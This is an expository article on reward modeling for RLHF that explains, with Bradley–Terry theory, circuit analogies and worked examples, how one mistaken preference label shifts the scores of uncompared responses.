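# How shared features let a reward model's comparison errors spread to responses nobody compared

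## What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model gives a response to a prompt a single number meant to measure the response's quality. AI developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training language models such as those behind chatbots. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, so developers fit the reward model to a limited set of judgements and then rely on it to score responses that no person will ever read.

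The judgements usually come as comparisons, which are training examples made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better response. People find it easier to choose between two responses than to score either one consistently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes labels from paid annotators, chatbot users who pick between two responses, AI models acting as judges, and automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Annotators often answer on a scale of several steps, from "A much better" to "B much better", but most training uses only which response they preferred. The label is also purely relative, and Lambert points out that the preferred response can be incorrect as long as it is better than the other.

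For the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?", *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) pairs a ten-word answer (better heart health, stronger muscles, less stress) with one that makes much the same points in four times as many words. If the short answer is better but an annotator chooses the padded one, the pair becomes a mistaken comparison, meaning one in which the worse response is labeled as better. The reward model will later score uncompared responses, which are responses that appear in no training comparison, such as answers about mortgages and tax returns. The mistaken comparison may raise the scores of padded answers there too.

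### From score differences to probabilities

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that item i beats item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths are awkward to work with because they must stay positive, so Lambert writes each one as the exponential of a score, p = e^r, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the winner's term. What remains is

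P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference rᵢ − rⱼ is the margin. A margin of 0 means an even chance, and a margin of 1 means a 73% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring response.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions under which annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each response has a true score. An annotator perceives each score with some personal error and picks the response that seems better. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. The model therefore allows for mistaken comparisons. When the true scores differ by 1, about 27% of labels should favour the worse response. Under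 the model, most mistakes occur between responses of similar quality, and they are assumed to have no other pattern.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. If the label on a prompt x favours response y⁺ over response y⁻, the model gives that label a probability of σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Multiplying these probabilities over all n comparisons gives the likelihood of the whole dataset. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n and flipping the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

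L = −(1/n) Σ ln σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The same formula shows how strongly a mistaken label affects training. Suppose the model currently favours the better response by a margin of 1. A correct label gives a loss of −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and a mistaken one gives a loss of −ln 0.27, about 1.31. The slope of the loss determines how strongly a training step pushes the margin. Its size is 0.27 for the correct label, which pushes the margin up, and 0.73 for the mistaken label, which pushes it down. A mistaken label therefore has the most effect where the model was confidently right. The loss is the same whether a label that contradicts the model is an annotator's slip or a valid correction.

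Scores enter the loss only as differences between two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the exercise question leaves every margin, every probability and the loss unchanged. The comparisons thus fix the scores for each prompt only up to a constant, which can differ between prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that annotators could just as well compare responses to different prompts, which would tie these constants together, but common practice is to compare within a prompt. Because within-prompt comparisons leave these constants undetermined, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises against reading the raw score as an amount of quality. A better test is how often the model gives the higher score to the response marked as better in held-out comparisons, which developers keep out of training.

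An error in a reward model does harm only when it raises the scores of some answers to a prompt relative to others. If it raises them all by the same amount, their ranking stays the same.

### A table of scores and a formula for scores

The simplest way to use the Bradley–Terry model is with a table that gives each item its own score and contains no other information about the items. This tabular model works well for a fixed set of competitors, such as the chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two chatbots. Sun and colleagues cite a ranking of 130 chatbots there from more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per chatbot.

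Responses to prompts are far harder to rank like this. In a typical dataset, annotators compare each response with just one other, once, so N responses yield only N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a theoretical minimum that grows in proportion to N log N. Some datasets have more comparisons per response. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Lambert recounts that annotators ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. Even then, no comparison links responses to different prompts, so the comparison graph, the network that links items somebody compared, splits into a separate group for each prompt.

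A table that stores a score for each compared response has no score for a response that nobody compared, and its other rows give no information about what that score should be. Adding more comparisons would not fix this. The table therefore can't work for RLHF, because the language model keeps writing new responses and each one needs a score, which has to be computed from the response itself.

Sports statisticians faced the same difficulty when rating a team before its first match. They dealt with it by predicting the team's strength from known facts, such as its composition or funding. Sun and colleagues trace the idea to a 1973 paper by Springall, which replaced the free scores of the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of features.

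A neural reward model does the same with features that a language model supplies. On the way to predicting the next word, a language model turns any text into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation. That list serves as the feature vector of the prompt and response. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the reward model takes the hidden representation at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) and passes it through a linear layer with a single output. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write the score as an inner product:

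r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩ = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_D h_D

Here h(x, y) is the feature vector, with D entries, and the linear head u has one weight for each entry. Training normally adjusts both the head and the network that produces the feature vector.

This formula can score any text, including text that did not exist when training ended, but it does not store a separate score for each response. A mistaken comparison can raise the score of the padded answer about exercise only by changing the head or the network, and both are used to compute every other score. Razin and colleagues found that the way such models' scores change during training depends on responses primarily through their hidden representations.

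Developers can also compute a score from the probability that a language model assigns to a response, without a linear head. According to the same analysis, raising one response's score in this design may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. Which responses an error affects therefore depends on how the model computes its scores as well as on which comparisons it was trained on.

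### Three sources of wrong scores

A trained reward model might score padded answers too high for several reasons, which need different remedies. Annotators may have mistakenly marked padded answers as better. Or the labels may all be right but the comparisons too few. If almost every long answer in the dataset was also the more thorough one, the data don't show whether annotators preferred length or thoroughness. The model may also be unable to express the true ranking because its feature vector represents length clearly and thoroughness hardly at all. Relabelling the data would not fix this last problem.

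Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse the shortage of comparisons and the limits of the model. They show that the number of comparisons needed for training depends on the margins between the compared responses and on how well the comparisons connect the responses. The model is limited because scores cannot represent some preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce those preferences. Training then settles on the closest fit, averaged over the pairs in the dataset, and even unlimited clean labels would not remove the remaining error.

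An error that spreads from one comparison to other responses starts with a mistaken label, but the other two sources of error, scarce comparisons and too few features, affect how far it spreads. When comparisons are scarce, there is little other data to outweigh the mistake. A model with few features may be unable to fit one mistaken label without changing the scores of many other responses.

Nobody knows exactly how common mistaken labels are. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results from running Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels, on five public datasets. It flagged between 1.4% of the samples (PKU-SafeRLHF) and 47.8% (SHP), with 39% for the widely used HH-RLHF. The high figures are doubtful because a dataset with nearly half its labels reversed would teach a reward model almost nothing. The paper also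 treats quality as a rating of single responses, so a decent answer that lost to a better one can look mislabelled. Even the low figures imply more than a thousand suspect labels per dataset.

### Random and systematic error

The effect of a mistaken label on a reward model depends heavily on whether other mistakes resemble it. Random errors are label flips that don't depend on what the responses are like, such as when an annotator loses concentration or clicks the wrong button. Asking the same person to judge a pair twice can reveal them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of answers to their own chatbot queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. If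 every judgement had the same independent chance of departing from a settled preference, 68% agreement would correspond to about one flipped label in five, though this is a rough estimate because only ten people took part.

Systematic error consists of mistaken comparisons that favour the same feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which underlies many openly available reward models. Where only one of the two responses used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists were surely the better answers, so this figure is not an error rate. But the mistakes in which a worse answer won because of its bullet points all favoured lists. Lambert names other preferences that can have the same effect, including those for long answers, flattery and strong openings. AI judges have such preferences too, and Pan and colleagues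 mention a tendency to favour wordy answers that are factually wrong.

Papers use these terms differently. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes errors much as above, by whether they push labels consistently in one direction. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) instead uses "systematic" for a disturbance that is equally likely to raise or lower the recorded strength of a preference and favours no feature.

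Annotators who answer inconsistently can also lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset in which people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half did. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) use the Bradley–Terry model to argue that averaging over more labels reduces independent errors centred on a stable preference but can leave a lasting shift in one direction. Their paper proposes a hypothesis about strained annotators and reports no measurements of its own.

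Both kinds of error reach the reward model one label at a time. In a table of free scores, the mistaken label on the exercise question could not affect the score of an answer about mortgages, because no chain of comparisons connects the two. In a neural reward model it can, and the size of the effect depends on how similar the responses' feature vectors are. A function called a kernel measures this similarity. When one label is wrong, which other scores move, in which direction, and by how much?

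## How a mistaken comparison spreads when every response has its own score

In a tabular model, a mistaken comparison spreads only through other comparisons. It spreads along the comparison graph, which links every two items that somebody has compared. One link can represent many comparisons, as when ten people judge the same pair. Statisticians studied such graphs long before reward models existed, mostly to rank players and teams. Their methods can be used to calculate how far and in which direction a single wrong label shifts every score. This calculation fails on the sparse data that developers collect for reward models.

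### One flipped label

When a table of scores is fitted to a set of comparisons, the scores predict the same number of wins for each item as it has in the data. This follows from the slope of the Bradley–Terry loss, which *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (Chen, 2023) gives in full. If one label is then changed from "i beats j" to "j beats i", item i has one win fewer than the scores predict and item j has one more. The new best-fitting scores make the predictions match the data again.

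Suppose that judges compared i and j nᵢⱼ times, and that the fitted scores give i a chance p of winning each time. The predicted number of wins for i over j is nᵢⱼp. Raising the margin by a small amount d raises that number by about nᵢⱼp(1 − p)d. The factor cᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼp(1 − p) is the weight of the link. If Δrᵢ is the change in the score of item i, the predictions match again when

Σₖ cᵢₖ(Δrᵢ − Δrₖ) = −1

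for item i, and when the same sum equals +1 for item j and 0 for every other item.

A matrix called the weighted Laplacian, here M, puts these equations in one line. It has a row and a column for each item. Each diagonal entry is the total weight of that item's links. The entry for two different items is minus the weight of the link between them, or zero if nobody compared them. Let eᵢ be the list of numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Then MΔr = −(eᵢ − eⱼ), and the solution is

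Δr = −M⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ)

Here M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. The Laplacian has no ordinary inverse because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any prediction. The pseudo-inverse gives the solution in which the changes sum to zero.

The right-hand side has the same size at any margin, because a flip removes the correct label's push and adds the mistaken label's, and the strengths of these two pushes always sum to 1 (0.27 and 0.73 at a margin of 1). The margin does affect the link's weight through the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for evenly matched items, about 0.20 at a margin of 1 and less than 0.05 at a margin of 3. A flip between unevenly matched items tends to move the scores further because their link has so little weight.

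The formula is a first-order approximation because it treats the weights as fixed while the scores change. It works well when the shift is small, which usually requires a fair number of comparisons involving the items.

### Scores as voltages

Chen reads equations of this kind as a description of an electrical circuit, as do Han, Luo and Xu (2026) in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. Each item is a junction, and each link is a wire whose conductance equals the link's weight, so a link of weight c has a resistance of 1/c. The score changes are voltages, and the flip is one unit of current that enters at j and leaves at i. By Ohm's law, the voltage difference across a wire is the current through it times its resistance. At every junction except i and j, as much current flows out as flows in, which is why the sum above is 0 for the items outside the flipped comparison.

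The effective resistance R(i, j) is the voltage difference between two junctions when one unit of current enters at one and leaves at the other. It is the resistance of the single wire that could replace the whole circuit between them:

R(i, j) = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ M⁺ (eᵢ − eⱼ)

One flip thus lowers the margin of i over j by R(i, j).

Two facts about circuits also apply to rankings. No two junctions can differ in voltage by more than the two where the current enters and leaves, so no other margin shifts by more than the margin of the mislabelled pair. Adding a wire never raises the effective resistance between any two junctions, so extra comparisons between any items cannot increase the shift in the mislabelled pair's margin if the other weights stay the same. They can, however, spread part of the shift to pairs it did not reach before.

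### An example with four items

Suppose A, B, C and D have equal true scores, and the ten judges on each linked pair split five to five. Each link then has a weight of 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and a resistance of 1 / 2.5 = 0.4.

Suppose the links first form a path, A–B–C–D, and one label on the A–B link is flipped from A to B. The current can flow only through the A–B wire, so B's score rises by 0.4 relative to A's. No current flows between B and C or between C and D, so the scores of B, C and D stay equal. An exact calculation gives almost the same result. A now has four wins out of ten against B, and a 40% chance of winning means that A's score minus B's is ln(4/6), or about −0.405.

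A has also lost 0.4 against C and D, although nobody compared A with either of them. A flip on the middle link, B–C, would affect more pairs. It would move A and B together relative to C and D, changing four margins by 0.4, although judges compared only one of those four pairs. An error on a path can therefore shift whole groups of items relative to each other without changing the order within each group.

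If ten more judges compare A with D and also split evenly, the path becomes a loop. The current from B to A can now take the direct wire, with a resistance of 0.4, or the route through C and D, with a total resistance of 1.2. Three quarters of it takes the direct wire, so the shift between A and B falls to 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. The other quarter goes through C and D and shifts each link on that route by 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. C now scores 0.1 higher than D, even though the judges who compared those two split evenly.

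The loop spreads the error because it has four links but only three free differences between scores. A path has three links and three free differences, so the scores can match every result exactly. Around the loop, the differences must sum to zero, so scores that match even splits on three links must also predict an even split on the fourth. If the fourth result is six-to-four, no set of scores can match all four links, and the best fit spreads the mismatch across them. The constraint is much tighter in large tables. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the model describes all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of n items with only n − 1 free numbers.

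If judges also compare the two remaining pairs, A with C and B with D, the shift between A and B drops to 0.2 and C and D have equal scores again.

| Pairs with a link | Shift between A and B | Shift between C and D | Largest effective resistance | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path (3 links) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Loop (4 links) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5 |
| All pairs (6 links) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 10 |

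The last column gives the spectral gap, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. It measures how well connected the graph is as a whole. The gap is zero when the graph consists of separate pieces, and small when only a few links join two large groups.

### Errors across a whole graph

Real data contain many labels that go against the true scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every label is a random draw, and its departure from the expected result acts like a small current on the link between the two items compared. The error in the fitted scores is approximately the sum of the voltages these currents produce. Because the departures are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the difference between i and j has a variance of about R(i, j), the same number that gives the shift from a single flip. For the path of four items, the typical error in the difference is √0.4, or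 0.63, between neighbours and √1.2, or 1.1, between the two ends.

In October 2026 Han and colleagues published a guarantee that covers every pair at once. For a large number of items n whose true scores lie within a bounded range, with probability at least 1 − 1/n², the error in the difference between any i and j is at most a constant times

√(R(i, j) log n) + (log n)²/λ₂

where λ₂ is the spectral gap. The first term depends on the pair. The second is the same for all pairs and covers what the first-order approximation leaves out. The guarantee requires a spectral gap that grows faster than (log n)².

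Earlier guarantees needed stronger assumptions or were less precise. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo, 2021) relaxed a 2012 result that applied only if any two items shared a fixed fraction of all items as common opponents. It assumed little more than a connected graph and enough comparisons per link. But its bound grows with the ratio between the largest and smallest number of opponents per item, and it has no term for the individual pair. Chen's bound uses the effective resistance for each pair, but Chen had to assume that the accumulated second-order errors stay small on every link, which is hard to check on an irregular graph. Han and colleagues need neither the ratio nor that condition. They take a single optimisation step from the true scores and bound the remaining distance to the fitted scores directly, whereas Chen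 followed the optimisation step by step.

Han and colleagues tested the result on a network of 1,076 tennis players and 124,005 professional matches from 1980 to 2024. The matches were spread very unevenly, with some players having 21 and others more than a thousand. They fitted scores to the real results, treated those scores as the truth and simulated new results from them. The square root of the effective resistance between two players was never above 0.638, so reversing one match would shift any two players' relative scores by at most roughly 0.41, the square of that number. For nine pairs that they examined closely, four of which had never met, the part of the error that the first-order formula misses was 1.6% to 10.3% of the square root of the resistance. The circuit is therefore a good approximation even on a large and uneven graph, at least when the results follow the Bradley–Terry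 model, as simulated ones do.

The second term, which depends on the spectral gap, also shows up in simulation, so it isn't just an artefact of the proof. In another simulation, judges compared each of two items with 2,046 others but never compared the two directly. The many parallel routes between the two items made their effective resistance tiny, but the error in their difference followed the spectral-gap term until each link had about 200 comparisons. Beyond that, the error followed the resistance term.

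All of these bounds assume that the labels are independent draws from the Bradley–Terry model. They cover random mistakes that occur at the rate the model implies, but not mistakes that all favour the same feature.

### What the comparisons can teach

The bounds above assume that true scores exist. Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead and ask which preferences the Bradley–Terry loss can recover. They show that, apart from a constant, the loss is an average over the pairs in the data. For each pair, it measures the mismatch between the rate at which people prefer one response and the rate that the scores predict. Pairs outside the data have no weight in this average. Even with unlimited labels and scores that can represent the preferences perfectly, training is guaranteed to recover the right rates only for pairs that have some chance of being in the data.

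Predictions about pairs nobody compared come from the structure of the model. On the path, the table predicts the margin of A over C by adding the margins of A over B and B over C. This is reasonable if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but it is also how the error from the flipped label between A and B spread to C.

When labels are limited, margin and connectivity also matter. Margin matters because a moderate error in the scores reverses the order of two responses only if their true scores are close. To measure connectivity, Pukdee and colleagues take two scoring functions that the model could express and divide how much they disagree on the training comparisons by how much they disagree on the responses of interest. They then find the minimum of this ratio across all such pairs of functions. If this minimum is close to zero, two functions can fit the training comparisons almost equally well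 and still rank other responses very differently.

Together, these two quantities set a lower limit on accuracy. For any threshold k, accuracy is at least the share of test pairs with a true margin of k or more, minus a penalty proportional to 1/(k² × connectivity). For a table of m items, connectivity is m times the spectral gap of the comparison graph, with each link weighted by its share of the comparisons. Weighting by share lets us compare the three arrangements above at the same total number of comparisons. Connectivity is 0.8 for the path, 2 for the loop and 2.7 for the full set of pairs.

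Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on 16 artificial items with known scores. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made them easier to learn, especially when there were few comparisons. When the rejected responses were nearly always very bad or very good, connectivity fell to a small fraction of its usual value, and accuracy also fell. High connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, which is consistent with a worst-case bound.

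They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. Each model's score was a weighted sum of a language model's features. They tested all the models on comparisons from UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
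| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst. Pukdee and colleagues attribute this to the datasets' focus on safety, while the test questions are more general. Four datasets are too few to separate this effect from other differences between them. The connectivity figures also look rough. Connectivity is 1 by definition when training and test comparisons have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback scored about 0.001 when tested on its own kind of data.

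### Preference datasets fall into tiny pieces

Ranking all N items requires a connected graph of comparisons, which has at least N − 1 links. A typical preference dataset has only N/2, about half as many. If every response appears in just one comparison, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons contains 20,000 responses in 10,000 separate pairs. Comparing responses to different prompts, as Sun and colleagues propose, would still leave separate pairs if each response appeared only once.

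A mistaken label on the exercise question leaves the scores for every other prompt exactly as they were, because the loss is a sum of separate parts, one for each group of responses linked by comparisons, and no score appears in more than one part. Correct labels have no effect on other prompts either. Bong and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* that no amount of data can rank two items from groups that nobody has compared with each other.

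Inside each piece, the mistake has its full effect. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that finite best-fitting scores exist only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. A pair with a single label fails this test, since one response has never lost. The loss keeps falling as the winner's score rises, so the best fit puts the winner infinitely far ahead. A mistaken label therefore gives the padded answer the unlimited lead that a correct label would have given the short answer. The flip formula no longer applies, because as the lead grows, the link's weight shrinks towards zero and its resistance grows without limit. Li and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, which keeps the lead finite, but which response is ahead still depends only on the one label.

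Longer rankings help less than the number of comparisons suggests. When an InstructGPT annotator ranks nine responses, all 36 comparisons come from that one ordering, so the top response again wins every comparison it appears in. If the annotator swaps two neighbouring responses by mistake, the 36 labels are still consistent with one another, so none of them contradicts the error, whereas in the loop of four items the other comparisons offset a quarter of it.

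Some ways of collecting data leave out even these links. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes a common method in which developers sample N responses to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst or a random one of the rest. With eight samples, the dataset keeps two responses and six remain uncompared. A larger N widens the margin between the paired responses, which makes each label more informative, but it also lowers connectivity because responses of medium quality rarely enter a comparison. The paper therefore recommends a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when they are plentiful.

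For an uncompared response, the connectivity of a table is zero. Two tables can agree on every training comparison and still give that response any two scores, so the lower limit on accuracy guarantees nothing. Fang and colleagues describe the tabular Bradley–Terry model as a logistic regression that represents each comparison as eᵢ − eⱼ, which gives every item a feature that no other item shares. A neural reward model uses feature vectors that overlap between responses, and this overlap connects groups of responses that no comparison links.

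## How a mistaken comparison spreads through fixed features

The simplest reward model that can score a response nobody compared keeps the language model frozen and trains only the linear head. Each response then has a fixed feature vector h, and comparisons can change only the weights u in its score, uᵀh. Developers usually train more than the head, but fixed features let us calculate how far one mistaken label moves the score of an uncompared response. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the same simplification in an early theory of RLHF, and later theoretical work such as *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still relies on it.

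### From one label to every margin

A comparison depends only on the difference between two feature vectors. From here on, x stands for such a difference and no longer for a prompt. If xᵢ is the feature vector of the preferred response in comparison i minus that of the other response, the margin is uᵀxᵢ, and the model gives the recorded label a probability of pᵢ = σ(uᵀxᵢ). Fitting the weights is then an ordinary logistic regression on feature differences, a view of the Bradley–Terry model that Sun and colleagues trace to a 1988 paper by Böckenholt. Training minimises the usual loss, summed over the comparisons, plus a penalty on large weights whose strength is ρ:

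Σ −ln σ(uᵀxᵢ) + (ρ/2)‖u‖²

At the best fit, the pushes from all the labels balance the pull of the penalty. As in the tabular model, flipping a label changes the total push by the same amount whatever the margin. If a comparison has a feature difference of x and the model gives its correct label a probability of p, flipping that label replaces a push of (1 − p)x with one of −px, a change of −x.

How far the weights then move depends on the curvature of the loss, which is the rate at which the pushes change as the weights change. The curvature is H + ρI, where I is the identity matrix and

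H = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ

The outer product xᵢxᵢᵀ is a square table with a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the product of two entries of xᵢ. The curvature factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which also appears in the link weights of the tabular model, is 1/4 at an even chance. The weights settle where (H + ρI)Δu = −x, so

Δu ≈ −(H + ρI)⁻¹x

For any other pair of responses with a feature difference of z, the margin changes by

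zᵀΔu ≈ −zᵀ(H + ρI)⁻¹x

The second pair need not be in the training data. It can consist of two responses that a language model writes a year later.

In the tabular model, no other margin could shift by more than that of the mislabelled pair, but with fixed features other margins can. If z is three times x, for example because one answer has three times as much padding, the margin of z shifts three times as far. When z points away from x, the flip raises the margin of z instead of lowering it.

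### The table as a special case

In the tabular model, each response has its own feature, so a comparison of i with j has the feature difference eᵢ − eⱼ. Each comparison's outer product adds its curvature factor to the diagonal entries of H for i and j and subtracts it from the two entries that link them, so H is the weighted Laplacian M. As ρ shrinks to zero, the formula for the weights becomes −M⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ), the same shift as in the electrical circuit.

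Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used this version of the formula to find the votes with the most effect on a ranking, then flipped those votes and refitted the scores. Random changes barely moved the ranking, but three flips chosen this way were enough to change which chatbot came first in a set of 57,477 votes between 64 chatbots. In a set of 3,355 expert judgements, it took 46 flips.

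Many rankings fall between a table and a pure feature model. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses a French website where users vote between chatbots. Its model gives each chatbot a free score and adds terms for the differences between the two answers in formatting, length and other presentation features. All votes share one set of formatting weights, so a careless vote for a bulleted answer can change the predicted result of a contest between two other chatbots if their answers differ in formatting.

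### Similarity between comparisons

The formula can also be written without any reference to individual features. Let the kernel k(a, b) be the inner product of the feature vectors of responses a and b. The similarity between two comparisons, a against b and c against d, is

K = k(a, c) − k(a, d) − k(b, c) + k(b, d)

which equals xᵀz. This subtraction explains how an error about exercise can reach answers about mortgages. Suppose a feature vector has three entries: one for the topic of exercise, one for the topic of mortgages, and the length in tens of words. The short and padded answers about exercise are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 4). Two answers about mortgages, also 30 words apart, are (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 5). The four kernel values are 2, 5, 8 and 20, and K = 2 − 5 − 8 + 20 = 9. Each comparison has the difference (0, 0, −3). The topic has cancelled out, because both responses to a prompt share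 it, and the two comparisons are identical as far as the model is concerned.

A standard matrix identity then turns the change in the other pair's margin into

−(1/ρ) [ K(z, x) − K(z, X) (K(X, X) + ρC⁻¹)⁻¹ K(X, x) ]

Here X stands for all the training comparisons, K(X, X) is the table of similarities between them, and C is a diagonal matrix of their curvature factors. The first term in the brackets is the direct similarity between the mistaken comparison and the other pair. The second is the part of that similarity that the training comparisons already constrain. If hundreds of the training comparisons are between responses of different lengths, the two terms nearly cancel and a single wrong label about length has little effect. If the mistaken comparison is the only one that resembles the other pair, the change is −K(z, x) / (ρ + cK(x, x)), where c is the mistaken comparison's curvature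 factor.

### Quality and list formatting

Suppose a reward model has two features, quality and list formatting, and 100 comparisons. In 96 of them, the responses differ by one unit of quality and have the same formatting. In the other four, the responses are equally good, but one is a list and the other is plain text. Let the penalty ρ be 1 and every curvature factor be 1/4. H is then diagonal, with entries 96/4 = 24 for quality and 4/4 = 1 for formatting, and adding the penalty gives 25 and 2. Flipping a quality label moves the quality weight by 1/25 = 0.04, while flipping a formatting label moves the formatting weight by 1/2 = 0.5, which is 12.5 times as far.

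An exact refit gives almost the same answer. If the four formatting labels are split two to two, the formatting weight is zero. Flipping one label so that lists are preferred three to one raises the best-fitting weight to 0.505. For quality, a curvature factor of 1/4 is slightly unrealistic, because judges would tend to favour the better response. But even with a quality weight of 1, a flipped quality label would move that weight by only 0.05.

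The shift of 0.5 applies to every unseen pair in which only one response is a list, even on topics that none of the 100 comparisons involved, such as mortgages. Suppose the quality weight is 0.4, and the model compares a good plain answer about mortgages with a list that is one unit worse. Before the flip, the plain answer scores 0.4 higher, which gives it a 60% chance of winning. After the flip, it scores 0.1 lower.

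Real responses usually differ in several ways at once. If we add one more comparison, between a better plain answer and a worse list, and flip its label so that the list wins, the mistake lowers the quality weight and raises the formatting weight, but by very unequal amounts.

| Flipped comparison | Change in quality weight | Change in formatting weight |
|---|---|---|
| Differs only in quality (one of 96) | −0.04 | 0 |
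| Differs only in formatting (one of 4) | 0 | +0.5 |
| Better plain answer against worse list (one added) | −0.035 | +0.44 |

The 96 other comparisons keep the quality weight almost constant, so the model fits the wrong label mostly by changing the weight on lists, which few comparisons constrain. An annotator's mistake about the quality of one answer therefore leads the model to prefer lists.

A mistake spreads further when other pairs are similar to the mislabelled one and when few other comparisons test the same direction in feature space. With ten more formatting comparisons, the shift from a flipped formatting label would fall from 0.5 to 0.22. Zhu and colleagues suggest using nearly the same quantity to choose new pairs for annotation: xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x, where Σ is the average outer product of the feature differences and λ is a small constant. The pairs most worth labelling are therefore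 also the ones where a wrong label does the most damage, so it makes sense to have several people judge them.

### Where the approximation fails

Like its tabular version, the formula is a first-order approximation. Much of the research on such approximations concerns removing training examples, where they can be badly wrong. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, trained logistic regressions on frozen embeddings of images, text and audio, a close analogue of a reward model with fixed features. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the examples, the usual first-order estimate of the effect was typically too small. It was accurate when there were far more examples than features, or when the penalty on the weights was strong.

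The estimate has an error for deletions because removing an example also removes the curvature it supplies. An example's leverage, p(1 − p)xᵀ(H + ρI)⁻¹x, is the share of the curvature in its own direction that it supplies. Dividing the estimate by one minus the leverage corrects most of the error for a single example. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that the estimate omits this effect even in linear regression and can therefore fail to identify the most influential example. This matters to a developer who deletes suspect comparisons instead of correcting them.

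A flip avoids this problem. Oyarhoseini and colleagues point out that the curvature depends on the features and not on the label, so the flip itself doesn't change it and no leverage correction applies. The formula still has some error because the curvature changes as the weights move. This error is small when the predicted shift in the flipped pair's own margin is well below 1, but it can be very large otherwise. Suppose only one comparison tests a feature and ρ is 0.01. The fitted weight is about 3.4 with the correct label and −3.4 with the mistaken one, a shift of 6.7. The formula predicts a shift of almost 24 because the loss is nearly flat at a margin of 3.4. When the labels start evenly split, the formula underestimates the shift instead. With four formatting labels and no penalty, it predicts a shift of 1.0, while the exact shift is ln 3, or about 1.1.

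A language model's feature vector has thousands of entries, so many comparisons may each be nearly the only one that tests some combination of features. For those comparisons, the formula predicts the direction of the change more reliably than its size.

It also assumes that the features stay fixed. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies the same first-order reasoning to neural reward models, where the features change as well. Zhu and colleagues extend their error bound to scores that are not linear in the weights, but the extended bound contains a term that does not shrink as more comparisons are added.

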